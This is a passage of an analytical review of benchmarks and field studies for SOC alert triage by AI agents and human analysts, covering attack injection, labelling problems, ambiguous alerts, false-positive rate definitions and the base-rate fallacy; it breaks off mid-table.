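*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives an agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no initial alert. The agent must find the malicious events and submit their exact timestamps. The attacks come from public recordings of 106 attack procedures. A program shifts the times and disguises the names of machines and users, which makes it harder for a model to rely on recordings from its training data.

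To pass, an agent must find at least half of the malicious events in every tactic. Tactics are the attacker's goals, such as stealing passwords or collecting data, as listed in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. Chona and colleagues consider this the minimum for unsupervised use in a security operations centre (SOC). Of the five models they tested, the best reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics and the other four reached it on none.

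A larger trial tested 11 models in more than 880 runs, with up to 50 queries per run. None passed. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 4.49% of the malicious events at an average cost of $17.98 a run. GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at around 2%. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports that the trial also included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2.

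Opus 4.6 has a second, much higher score. It found an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic, with 63% on its best tactic and 25% on Collection. Both scores can be right if some tactics produce far more events than others. For example, an agent that finds 9 of 10 events in one tactic and 20 of 1,000 in another averages 46% per tactic but finds only 2.9% of all events. A reader who sees only "4.49%" may therefore think the agents noticed less of the attack than they did.

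The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI agents for SOCs and whose chief executive is Kumar. Simbian concludes that a model needs a "harness" of company knowledge and structured investigation steps, which closely resembles its own product. It also claims 95% accuracy for its system in customers' networks, but that figure doesn't come from the benchmark, so it can't show how much a harness would improve the benchmark scores. Because Simbian has a commercial interest in the harness, the harness should be tested on the same logs, though that interest is no reason to dismiss the models' scores.

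Most of the difficulty here seems to come from searching 100,000 records with only fifty queries, and some models ended the search before using them all. Some events may also be ambiguous, since administrators' ordinary work can resemble an attacker's exploration. But Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from Sigma rules, a public format for detection rules, which suggests that a defender with the right rules could find many of the events by matching patterns. Running those rules on the logs would provide a useful baseline for this shortcut and show how many harmless events also match.

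The hard part of ExCyTIn-Bench is following the trail from a known attack alert. For each of the eight simulated attacks, Wu and colleagues drew a graph linking every alert to the users, machines and addresses that appear in it. They picked pairs of alerts and had a language model write a question that starts at one alert and has its answer at the other. An example in SC Media's *Microsoft announces open-source benchmark for AI agent cybersecurity investigations* asks for the security identifier of the account behind a suspicious inbox rule. The test has 589 such questions. GPT-5 led in October 2025 with an average reward of 56.2%. In the 2026 version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 60.6%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 58.2%.

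The agents get no description of the 57 tables and have to work out what each one contains. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully correlated with reward at 0.86. Stronger models may be better at both, but another experiment also suggests that search is the main obstacle. When Wu and colleagues removed the raw logs and left only the alert tables, GPT-4o's reward rose from 0.260 to 0.459. Extending the logs from a single incident to the full 44 days lowered the reward only from 0.260 to 0.248, partly because many questions mention a time. Ambiguity adds little difficulty, since every question has a definite answer in the database.

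CyberSOCEval consists of two sets of questions, with no database to search. The first set has 609 multiple-choice questions about reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine on which the researchers ran malicious software and recorded what it did. Models answered 23% to 34% of these correctly. The second set has 588 questions about 45 published reports on attackers and their methods, and models scored 43% to 53%. These results predate GPT-5 and Claude 4.

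Shortening the sandbox reports made almost no difference to the low malware scores, so volume does not explain them. They are partly due to the marking. A question can have several correct options, and an answer counts only if it includes all of them and nothing else. On a question with ten options, a model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole set right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In the second part, models did 5 to 10 points better with reports as text instead of images, so some of the difficulty was in reading the page. The questions require interpretation, but every sandbox report describes software already known to be malicious. Deason and colleagues leave triage to future work, partly because analysts may disagree about the correct priority within a particular organisation.

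### Fidelity at the expense of control

Jankowski acknowledges that nobody has checked NetForge's behaviour against real network logs or a live exercise with human attackers, and he warns that results do not transfer to working systems without further study. He also acknowledges that probability determines whether an attack succeeds, that no exploit code runs, and that the benign background comes from a simple mixture of templates. A program that reads text can partly tell this background from the attack by vocabulary alone, which is the separability problem again.

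One remedy is to put a real security product into the test. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) used Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that monitors the machines in a network, raises alerts and can block activity automatically. Prinos and Brush installed it in a laboratory network of eight machines and attacked the network with NodeZero, an automated attack tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. The AI agent under test chooses which of Defender's protective rules to switch on, but doesn't triage alerts. NodeZero then attacks again, and the agent receives the results and can change its choice. Prinos and Brush compared two language models in four pairs of trials, with 20 attacks in all.

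The detection product raised alerts on harmless activity that nobody had scripted. One rule is meant to stop attackers from stealing passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. It fired 55 times, and 38 of those events came from svchost.exe, a standard Windows program that runs background services. The laboratory had no simulated staff, so a real detection product can raise misleading alerts even on an idle network.

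But runs with the same setup no longer give consistent results. On 18 May, with none of the agent's rules switched on, Defender's automatic response blocked activity 111 times during an attack. Two days later, with the same network and settings, it blocked activity 991 times. In early trials, it had stopped NodeZero so thoroughly that several attacks in a row produced almost no data, and Prinos and Brush had to start clearing old alerts between runs. They also switched off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft can change it at any time. This gave them more control over the test but made the Defender they tested less like the one customers use.

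A score based on total blocks would also have mostly measured Microsoft's software rather than the agents' performance. The rules that the agents chose accounted for 1.8% of recorded blocks in the trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.7% in those with Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B. Nearly all the rest came from Defender's automatic response, which the agents did not control. Even the count for the agents' own rules is uncertain, because Defender reports such an event at most once an hour for each process.

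A single attack took one to two hours, whereas NetForge simulates thousands of steps a second, so even four pairs of trials made a substantial experiment. In six of the eight trials, the agents settled on the same three rules. Prinos and Brush present the comparison as a demonstration of their method, and it gives little basis for ranking the two models.

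## The case for testing defenders on operational traffic

Prinos and Brush put a real detection product into a laboratory where nobody worked. Supporters of the third position also want real people, so they would test defenders on the traffic of a working organisation, where scanners, forgotten tools and odd habits set off benign alerts, and add their own attacks. The testers then don't have to script staff behaviour, and they still have a list of attacks to score against. Much of the trouble with this approach comes from the attack alerts, which are still artificial even though the benign alerts are real.

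### A method from gravitational-wave astronomy

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a method and a free tool for this kind of testing. The idea comes from LIGO, an American observatory that looks for gravitational waves. Like a security operations centre, LIGO searches for rare events without an independent list of the ones that happened.

The physicists therefore add signals themselves. A device pushes on one of the detector's mirrors so that the instrument reacts almost as it would to a passing wave, and the analysts check whether their software recovers the signal (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016, *Validating gravitational-wave detections*). In LIGO's earlier years, some of these were "blind injections", known only to a small team. The best-known one was on 16 September 2010 (GWOSC, *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*). The analysts wrote and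 approved a paper announcing the discovery before they learned that the signal was fake (LIGO Scientific Collaboration, *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*).

SAIBERSOC works in four steps. The testers first build a library of attack traces, each a recording of the network traffic from one phase of an attack, such as a port scan or a password-guessing attempt. They then string several traces together in the order a real intruder would follow, and rewrite the addresses so the victim is a machine on the monitored network. The inserted addresses also provide the answer key. The tool replays the attack to the SOC's sensors, either on the live network or in a separate copy of the SOC that receives recorded traffic. The detection tools raise alerts as they would for any other traffic, and the analysts investigate without knowing what the attack is or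 when it starts. Finally, a program compares their reports with the answer key.

Injecting attacks into operational traffic tests the whole SOC, including its detection rules. If the rules fire on 70% of the injected attacks and the analysts escalate 80% of those, the SOC catches 56%. A manager who reads that figure as the analysts' recall will underestimate them. To measure triage, testers have to count only the attacks that raised an alert.

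The comparison with LIGO also has a limit. Biwer and colleagues say that pushing a mirror differs slightly from the effect of a real gravitational wave, but that the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. Physicists also have a theory that predicts the signal from two merging black holes, but no one has one for next year's intrusions. Recall on injected attacks therefore measures only the share of attacks from the library that a defender detects.

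### An experiment with 63 groups of students

Rosso and colleagues tested the method at a Dutch university, in a SOC that monitors the mathematics and computer science department. The defenders were 124 master's students in 63 groups, mostly pairs. The researchers injected two attacks into traffic that the SOC had recorded during working hours, and the students watched the resulting alerts for 50 minutes.

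One attack imitated Mirai, malicious software that takes over devices by guessing their passwords. It contacted blacklisted addresses and set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the mail server Exim and set off only one. About half the groups worked with the default rules of Suricata, the detection tool. For the rest, the researchers switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules. The disabled rules detect activity the university allows, such as the use of chat programs and the anonymity network Tor. Neither attack triggers them, so the two conditions differed only in the number of irrelevant alerts.

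| | Default rules | Fewer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 32 | 31 |
| Reported Mirai | 10 | 12 |
| Reported Exim | 9 | 17 |
| Reported both | 1 | 7 |
| Reported neither | 14 | 9 |
| Reports about something else | 54 | 60 |

(The published counts and percentages imply the figures for "both" and "neither". The paper swaps the two group sizes in one place, but its percentages fit the sizes given here.)

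With fewer rules, 17 of 31 groups (55%) reported Exim, compared with 9 of 32 (28%) with the default rules, so the share roughly doubled. The odds ratio is about 3.1, or 3.04 (p = 0.03) by the slightly different formula Rosso and colleagues used. They describe this as three times more likely, which treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. For reporting both attacks, the odds ratio is 8.49 (p = 0.02), but it rests on only eight groups. Among groups that found at least one attack, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.09). There was no clear difference for Mirai, the noisier attack.

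The researchers had also predicted that the change would not affect how well the groups described an attack once they had found it, and they saw no significant difference. This result offers only limited support for the prediction because the comparisons involved just 22 reports on Mirai and 26 on Exim.

The method detected a small change in a SOC's set-up, which is what the experiment was meant to test. The result is weaker evidence of judgement, because a group that simply opened the high-priority alerts first would have found both attacks without weighing any innocent explanation. Real background traffic doesn't make an attack alert ambiguous if the attack contacts a blacklisted address. Most groups still missed at least one attack, and Rosso and colleagues suggest that those with the default rules had too many alerts or too little time.

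The scoring also encouraged the students to report a lot. They knew there was at least one attack, earned exam credit for finding one, and could file up to five reports with no penalty for wrong ones. Groups with fewer rules filed 2.9 reports on average, and the others filed 2.3. Wild guesses would rarely have worked, because a report counted only if it named both the attacker's and the victim's address. Still, some of the advantage may have come from being more willing to report rather than better at detecting attacks.

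On a live network, numbers become a problem too. To estimate a recall of around 0.8 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

independent attacks. At one a week that takes almost five years, and by then the staff and the rules will have changed. Injecting them faster raises the prevalence, and rare attacks were one of the reasons for using operational traffic in the first place. Comparing two set-ups on the same recording, as Rosso and colleagues did, is much more practical.

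### Attacks that nobody injected

The students filed 162 reports, 48 of which described an injected attack. The other 114 count as wrong, but the traffic was real, and some of it could have come from real intruders. Rosso and colleagues investigated the most significant background alerts and found no sign of an attack, but they say they cannot guarantee there was none.

Aviv and Haeberlen's *Challenges in Experimenting with Botnet Detection Systems* looked at how researchers test programs that find botnets, networks of infected machines under one attacker's control. Researchers usually added recorded botnet traffic to ordinary traffic from their own campus. In one such test, the detector caught fewer of the planted bots than its designers expected. Some of the machines chosen as bots had been visiting a different suspicious site in the background traffic, so the program grouped them separately.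 The researchers had anonymised the traffic, so nobody could find out whether those visits were harmless or signs of a real infection.

Unlabelled real attacks in the background traffic can lower a defender's measured precision. At Yang and colleagues' figure of 0.01%, 100,000 background alerts would include 10 from successful attacks. Suppose the testers inject attacks that add 20 more alerts, and a defender escalates 8 of the 10, 16 of the 20 and 16 harmless alerts. Its true precision is 24/40 = 0.60. The testers calculate 16/40 = 0.40, because their answer key lists only the injected attacks and so counts the 8 alerts from real attacks as false positives. Recall on the injected attacks is still correct, at 0.80.

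This objection is a good reason to distrust precision measured on operational traffic, but a weaker one to distrust recall. It is also easier to deal with inside the organisation, because a SOC can send someone to examine the machine behind a disputed report, while outsiders with an anonymised recording can't.

### Injected traffic can give itself away

A defender can also spot injected attacks for the wrong reason if the attacks carry traces of how the testers made them. In *Salting Public Traces with Attack Traffic to Test Flow Classifiers*, Celik, Raghuram and colleagues found one such trace in the timing. They ran a small botnet on virtual machines and compared its traffic with a recording from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Messages between the virtual machines got replies much faster than messages on the real network, which had further to travel. A program trained on the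 mixture could find the botnet by looking for fast replies. To fix this, the researchers measured the delays in the real traffic, drew delays at random from that distribution, and rewrote the botnet's timestamps to match.

*On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2019) presents ID2T, a tool that does this more generally. It analyses the background traffic, then generates an attack with matching properties. If the recording contains only local addresses, for example, the attack comes from a local address by default. This works well for scans and most attempts to exploit a flaw. It works less well for attacks that change how the network behaves, such as floods, because injected traffic can't slow down messages that have already been recorded, and ID2T can only approximate the slowdown.

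If testers inject only network traffic, no malicious program runs on the victim's machine, however closely the injected traffic matches the network's own. An analyst who checks that machine's logs after an alert will find nothing and may close the alert, so the test would penalize the more careful defender. The students could not run into this problem because the university's SOC monitored only network traffic. Rosso and colleagues say the method can include events from the machines themselves, and it would have to in a SOC that collects such events.

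LIGO's fake signals also leave traces. Evans, in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, writes that blind injections are "only blind by convention", since any member of the collaboration could find them in the control system's records. When the first real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, many of the scientists who heard of it assumed it was another fake. In the note, Evans follows the signal through some 30 recorded channels to show that nobody had injected it. A SOC that regularly injects attacks runs the same risk with higher stakes, because an analyst may mistake a real intruder for a test. Someone with access to the list of injections has to be available whenever an analyst suspects a drill. LIGO made no blind injections in the first observing run of its upgraded detectors and, as of 2016, planned no more.

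### Rebuilding real investigations in the cloud

Owners of real traffic rarely share it because of what it reveals. Only two of the 14 botnet papers with background recordings that Aviv and Haeberlen examined relied entirely on public recordings. Rosso and colleagues let their students see the alerts but not the raw traffic, which protected the people at the university but withheld evidence that an analyst might want.

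*SIR-Bench* is an attempt to get around this by keeping the pattern of a real case and rebuilding everything else. Its designers, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), started from 129 anonymised patterns in the company's incident records. For each pattern, a program sets up a cloud environment with servers, storage and permissions similar to the original's, and carries out the attack there. The environment produces genuine logs, and security engineers decide what a thorough investigation should find in them. A language model then writes variations with other names, regions and techniques, bringing the total to 794 cases.

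Some of the 129 patterns came from investigations that had ended in a false alarm. The designers turned these into attack cases by carrying out real attack steps in the same kind of environment. This is one of the benchmark's better ideas, because a defender can't dismiss a case just because its setting resembles a past false alarm.

Of the 794 cases, 319 (40.2%) are benign. They include administrators' work that resembles an attack, files made public on purpose, and access by a partner company. AWS's agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the benign cases. The designers say experienced human analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of benign cases, but those figures come from SOC records rather than from these cases, so the comparison shows little about whether the agent is better than the analysts.

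Benign cases of this kind are much closer to ambiguous alerts than a successful mail login is, but they are still not operational traffic. The designers generated them so that an investigation always finds clear evidence of innocence, which real investigations sometimes don't. The attacks also run from a separate AWS account, on a dedicated machine with Kali, a version of Linux for security testing. If no benign activity comes from that account, a defender could tell attacks from benign cases by the source account alone. A baseline that classifies cases using only the source account would show whether this shortcut works.

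Some of the published numbers need correcting as well. The detection rates for the four categories of attack are consistent with the overall 97.1%, but the dismissal rates imply that about 100 false alarms were not dismissed, instead of the 85 reported, which would make the overall dismissal rate 68.6%. *SIR-Bench* also counts findings that go beyond the alert, to catch agents that merely repeat it. According to its tables, 64.6% of attack cases yielded at least three such findings and 68.4% yielded at least five, which is impossible. Outsiders can't resolve these discrepancies yet, because as of April 2026 the designers had only announced plans to release the cases.

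The agent did worst on benign cases involving suspicious files, correctly dismissing only 47.8% of them. The available logs record requests to the cloud service but not what happens inside a server, so the evidence needed to clear such a case is often missing. The low score therefore reflects gaps in the logs more than the agent's judgement.

### Analysts' verdicts as the answer key

Another option is to use investigations that analysts have already finished instead of injecting attacks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) collected several thousand of these from production SOCs for *CORTEX*, covering ten scenarios such as unusual logins, new user accounts and permission changes. Each record contains the original data, the analyst's steps and searches, the results, and the verdict. The researchers replaced the names of people and machines with pseudonyms. Unlike a list of injected attacks, these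 records show how analysts handled alerts that weren't created for a test.

CORTEX is a team of language-model agents. One picks the procedure for the alert, others collect evidence, and another decides. On alerts that called for action, CORTEX reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools and 0.61 for a model that only read the alert. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent with tools, but the paper's definition of that rate is hard to follow and may not be the share of benign alerts escalated.

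The labels record what an analyst decided, not what caused the alert. If the analyst closed an alert that came from an intruder, the label is wrong, and a defender who spots the intruder is marked incorrect. The label "actionable" is also broader than "attack", since a SOC may want to follow up a harmless change. Cases the analyst couldn't resolve are labelled "undetermined" and count as non-actionable, so the main score treats closing them as correct, even though they may well be the most ambiguous alerts in the collection.

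Several of the procedures require little judgment. For suspicious access to files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, CORTEX runs no searches and escalates only if the alert's risk score is above 1,000. It escalates every alert from one security product. If the analysts followed similar rules, a good score shows that the agents apply the company's policy consistently. That is useful to the company, but a lookup on one field could apply part of the policy. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, which sells SOC software, so an independent check of this kind would be useful.

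### GreyNoise's index

In November 2026 the security company GreyNoise launched the *AI Cyber Index*, a benchmark that also draws on real activity. It uses the company's own sensors, which are decoy systems that attract attackers on the internet. The attacks are therefore real, but nobody does their ordinary work on a decoy. This is roughly the opposite of SAIBERSOC, which combines real benign traffic with artificial attacks.

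The launch version tested 46 models on 145 problems of three kinds, which GreyNoise's *Threat Insights* page describes. In the first, the model sees one malicious session and writes a rule to detect the same attack in other forms. GreyNoise also runs the rule on unrelated traffic and on a "benign twin", a copy of the attack without the malicious content, and deducts points for every match. A rule that recognises only the requested web address matches the twin. The second kind applies the same test to rules for detecting malicious files. In the third, the model gets an alert about a server sending requests to the internet and has to trace the cause through recorded data that also contains failed attacks and harmless decoys.

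Only the third task resembles a SOC analyst's investigation, and it makes up 15% of the total score. Its server is always compromised, so the model never has to decide whether to close the alert. Skill at one task is also a poor predictor of skill at another. A model called Beam 1.0 scored 92.5% on these investigations and 8.3% on network rules, while GPT-5.4 scored 4.6% on the investigations and 70.3% on the rules.

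The overall ranking depends on whether GreyNoise scores refusals as zero. Without that penalty, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 74.2%, but it refused 16.5% of its attempts, many of which involved real malicious files. With the penalty, it fell to 63.9% and Grok 4.5 led with 71.7%. A SOC may reasonably care about both scores, but only the unpenalised one measures how well the model does when it answers.

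GreyNoise sells threat data to defenders, and the index scores models against the same labelled data. The company benefits if buyers come to see its labels as the standard, and a model that correctly disagrees with a label loses points. That doesn't mean the labels are wrong. The index also contains no live alerts from an organisation, so it can't support a claim about triaging them.

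## How ambiguous real alerts are

The arguments against simulated tests and for operational traffic both depend on attack and benign alerts being harder to tell apart in a working SOC than in a simulation. If they weren't, a benchmark like ALERT-BENCH would be a fair sample of the job. The evidence comes from interviews with analysts, one large count of alerts by cause, and many published "false-positive rates" that measure different things.

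### One analyst's estimate of 99%

Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 people who work in SOCs, then used the answers to plan their 21 interviews. Fourteen of those surveyed agreed that their tools often report a security event when there is none, and two disagreed. Some also estimated how many of the alerts they process are genuine. One said 1 in 100, and another said 50 in 200.

The 99% in their paper's title comes from an interview with a lead analyst at a British company that monitors other firms' networks. "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," the analyst said, adding that the team still had to look at them. The figure is one person's estimate for one SOC, not a count or an average over the seven SOCs in the study.

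Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of these alerts are benign triggers, not mistakes by the tools, so the figure doesn't mean that the tools are wrong 99% of the time. Some of these alerts are also easy to judge. One interviewee's example was a rule that reports outdated versions of Java. The rule is right every time, but many companies run old versions, and an analyst who knows that a company has accepted the risk can close the alert at once.

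Five of the seven SOCs monitor customers' networks. Their analysts know only what the customers tell them, and may therefore lack context more often than an in-house team. Alahmadi and colleagues also recruited through existing contacts, mostly in Britain and in the security industry, so the interviews show what kinds of difficulty exist but not how common each is.

### A count by cause

Yang and colleagues worked with the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois to sort 14.4 million alerts by cause. The alerts came from the center's network monitoring tool, Zeek, between December 2020 and July 2022.

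| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

For successful attacks, the researchers matched alerts to the SOC's investigation reports by address and date. For failed attempts, they took the alerts whose source the centre's router had blocked automatically and removed the harmless ones. Two SOC analysts then helped them write rules for recognising benign triggers. They counted only clear cases and left all other alerts as unknown.

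According to the paper's list of incidents, the 1,114 alerts behind the 0.01% come from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them come from a single database server that an intruder took over and used to scan other machines. Without that server's alerts, the share would have been about a hundredth as large. Over the longer period from 2018 to 2022, Zeek raised no relevant alert for four of the 11 successful attacks.

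The 49% also includes alerts that are not ambiguous. More than a third of the benign triggers, 2.55 million, report things like logging system failures, which nobody would mistake for an intruder. Another 2.69 million came from outside security companies testing the centre's defences, and 0.19 million from its own scanners. Those alerts resemble attacks because testers use attackers' methods. Together they make up about 20% of all alerts, or slightly less if some fall into both groups. Most date from early 2022, when the testers were checking for a newly discovered flaw in a widely used program called Log4j, so the figure might be very different in another year.

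This still differs clearly from ALERT-BENCH, where the attacker caused every web-server error. At the supercomputing centre, attackers' failed scans produced about 26% of the alerts, and legitimate scans and tests produced up to 20%, so a defender that escalated every sign of scanning would often be wrong.

Analysts can close most of these alerts by checking a list of the testers' addresses, but such lists are never complete. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts and weren't on the list of known scanners. Some belonged to web crawlers, and others to scanners that another department had set up without telling the SOC. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had installed to test the automatic blocking and never documented.

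All of this describes one SOC with an unusually open network, which researchers log in to from all over the world. The count also leaves out alerts generated on the machines themselves, so it can't show how often an administrator's commands look like an intruder's.

### Why published rates range from 20% to 99%

Some of the spread comes from the two meanings of "false-positive rate", which is a share of the benign alerts in statistics but a share of the whole queue in a SOC. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found papers using each of these as the "false alarm rate", and others using the share of attacks that raised no alarm.

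Even with the same denominator, people disagree about what counts as false. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) reports that analysts graded 19% of security incidents, which are groups of related alerts, as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as benign positives, meaning real but harmless. The false-positive rate is therefore 35%, or 81% if benign positives count as false. The range is wider in Yang and colleagues' data. Only the unknown alerts, 24% of the total, could be false alarms in the strict sense, but 99.99% of all alerts did not come from a successful attack.

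The rate also depends on how heavily alerts are filtered before anyone counts them. Uetz and colleagues cite a SOC that reported its rate fell from 78% to 48% after it began combining alerts into risk scores and showing analysts only the high-scoring activity. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors a company's AI agents for signs of attack. Of the sessions that two earlier stages passed on to analysts, the analysts judged 34% to be real threats, 49% to be false positives, and 17% to be real but not malicious, mostly the work of the company's own security testers.

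Engineers also filter alerts at the source by adding exclusions to noisy rules. For example, one rule that reports deleted Windows tasks now ignores deletions by machine accounts, because upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program kept setting it off. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, followed a public collection of rules over nine years and counted 1,642 additions of exclusions and 304 withdrawals. Each addition can lower the false-positive rate without anyone getting better at triage, but it can also hide an attack. Of the exclusions based on a file's location, 64% would cover any ordinary program with the right file name. Engineers accept this partly because the log record often contains nothing that separates an attack from harmless activity, which makes a more precise rule impossible.

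Finally, a rate based on analysts' verdicts excludes the incidents they never got to. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations had up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. Analysts don't choose which incidents to resolve at random, so the unresolved ones may be a quite different mix from the resolved ones.

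| Rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Benign cases that experienced analysts fail to dismiss | *SIR-Bench* |
| At most 24% | Alerts that may be false alarms in the strict sense | Yang and colleagues |
| 35% or 81% | Graded incidents, without or with benign positives | *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* |
| 78%, then 48% | One SOC's rate before and after risk scoring | Uetz and colleagues |
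| 49% or 66% | Reviewed AI-agent sessions, without or with non-malicious ones | *ADR* |
| 52% | Executives' answers in a survey by the security company FireEye | Erbacher |
| 99% | One analyst's estimate | Alahmadi and colleagues |
| 99.99% | Alerts not from a successful attack | Yang and colleagues |

Only the top row is a false-positive rate in the statistical sense. None of the rows measures ambiguity.

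### Facts that the log does not contain

In an invented but ordinary alert, the account k.larsen uses PsExec at 22:40 to run a command on a file server from another machine. PsExec is a Microsoft tool that both administrators and intruders use to control computers remotely. The log records the account, the two machines, the command and the time. An administrator installing an update and an intruder with a stolen password could leave the same record.

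The facts that would help are in other places, such as the staff directory, the inventory of machines and the record of planned changes:

| Fact | Suggests legitimate work | Suggests an attack | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account role | Larsen runs the servers | Larsen works in payroll | An intruder may have an administrator's password |
| Asset purpose | The command came from a machine reserved for administration | It came from the reception desk | An intruder may control that machine |
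| Change record | Someone approved this command on this server for tonight | Nobody planned any work | Administrators do urgent repairs without a record |

The decision is easy if all three agree. It is harder when an administrator's account is used on the right machine but there is no change record. The analyst then has to phone Larsen instead of emailing, because an intruder with Larsen's password could answer the email.

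Analysts also use facts about the customer's business. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought it. Another was misled when a customer's network went silent on a Friday, which was not a working day there. Analysts can't just assume that such a reason exists. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of how to assess SOC reports, treats a report as defective if it closes an alert because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes" without explaining the context.

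Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events stay ambiguous without information such as account roles, asset purpose, approved maintenance and change records, which they say could be added to their system. The agents in ALERT-BENCH had no staff directory or change records, so the benchmark can't show whether they would have used this information well.

In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) designed a test in which this kind of fact identifies the cause of an alert. One alert reports a jump in failed logins and web errors. It has eight possible causes, including an attack, an authorised scan and an administration page left open to the internet, plus a ninth option for anything else. Their program starts by giving each of the nine options a probability of 11.1%. The source addresses look normal, which leaves four causes at 23.8% each. The pattern of requests also looks normal, which leaves three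 at 32.7% each. The program then reads the administration page's configuration, finds that the page requires no password, and raises the probability that the open page is the cause to 96.6%. A threat-intelligence lookup would have helped much less, because it returns "malicious" for three different attacks.

### Alerts that stay undecided

In Liu and Wang's simulated network, every cause leaves some trace that no other cause produces. Real analysts can't count on having such a trace. Sometimes the evidence has been lost. To save space, Zeek merges many scanning alerts into one and leaves out the list of machines scanned, so only 7.5 million of the supercomputing centre's 14.4 million alerts identified a target. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years. In other cases, the analyst can't see the evidence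 because the traffic is encrypted or the customer's network diagrams are classified.

A better-equipped SOC could resolve those alerts, but not one in which an administrator with the right role, on the right machine, uses an approved copying job to steal files. The theft differs from routine work only in the administrator's intention, which nobody has recorded.

The supercomputing centre's 24% of unknown alerts isn't a reliable measure of this remainder. Yang and colleagues sorted alerts by rules and didn't investigate each one, so many of the unknowns may have had an answer that nobody looked for. Their investigation reports give a better indication of how often thorough work finds an answer. Of 227 confirmed attacks over 20 years, the SOC established how the attacker had broken in for 178, or 78%, though the analysts already knew in these cases that an attack had happened.

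Two competent analysts may also judge the same evidence differently. Interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts who work for outside customers tend to report anything suspicious as a precaution. Freitas and colleagues had experts rate the priority of 9,980 incidents and settled disagreements by adjudication. The final labels are usable as an answer key, but they don't show which incidents the experts disagreed about. An incident's priority also doesn't establish its cause, since a genuine attack can be unimportant.

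Liu and Wang provide more indirect evidence from GUIDE, Microsoft's public dataset of graded incidents. They measured the uncertainty of the grades in bits, where 0 means that every incident has the same grade and 1.58 means that all three grades are equally common. The grades have 1.50 bits of uncertainty, and knowing which organisation an incident belongs to removes 1.03 of them, or 69%. Some organisations gave every incident the same grade, which is inevitable for those with only one graded incident. The differences between organisations may reflect their networks or their grading habits. Because grading habits could be the cause, analysts' verdicts are a doubtful answer key for a benchmark that combines organisations. Measuring disagreement properly would require several analysts to grade the same alerts independently.

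### Axelsson's base-rate result

Rare attacks cause trouble even when no alert is ambiguous. The standard demonstration is by Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small organisation whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so the probability that a given record belongs to an intrusion is

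P(intrusion) = 2 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(intrusion | alarm) = 0.00002 *r* / (0.00002 *r* + 0.99998 *f*),

where *r* is the share of intrusion records that raise an alarm and *f* the share of other records that do. This is the precision formula again, with a prevalence of 0.00002.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, *f*, because harmless records outnumber intrusion records by 50,000 to 1. If the detector misses nothing (*r* = 1) and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. That share falls to 2% if it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000. Missing more intrusions makes much less difference. With *r* = 0.7 and the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still genuine.

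The detector with *f* = 0.001 has a false-positive rate of 0.1% in the statistical sense (the share of benign events that trigger an alert) and 98% in the sense that SOC staff use (the share of alerts that are false). A vendor could therefore advertise a rate of 0.1% while an analyst reports 98% for the same product.

Axelsson was writing about detectors, which choose the events that become alerts. Triage comes a step later, when the detector has already discarded most of the harmless events, so prevalence is higher, but the formula is the same. Take an agent with a recall of 96.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.17%, as AIDA had on ALERT-BENCH, and give it 100,000 alerts:

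| Prevalence | Attack alerts | Attack alerts escalated | Benign alerts escalated | Precision |
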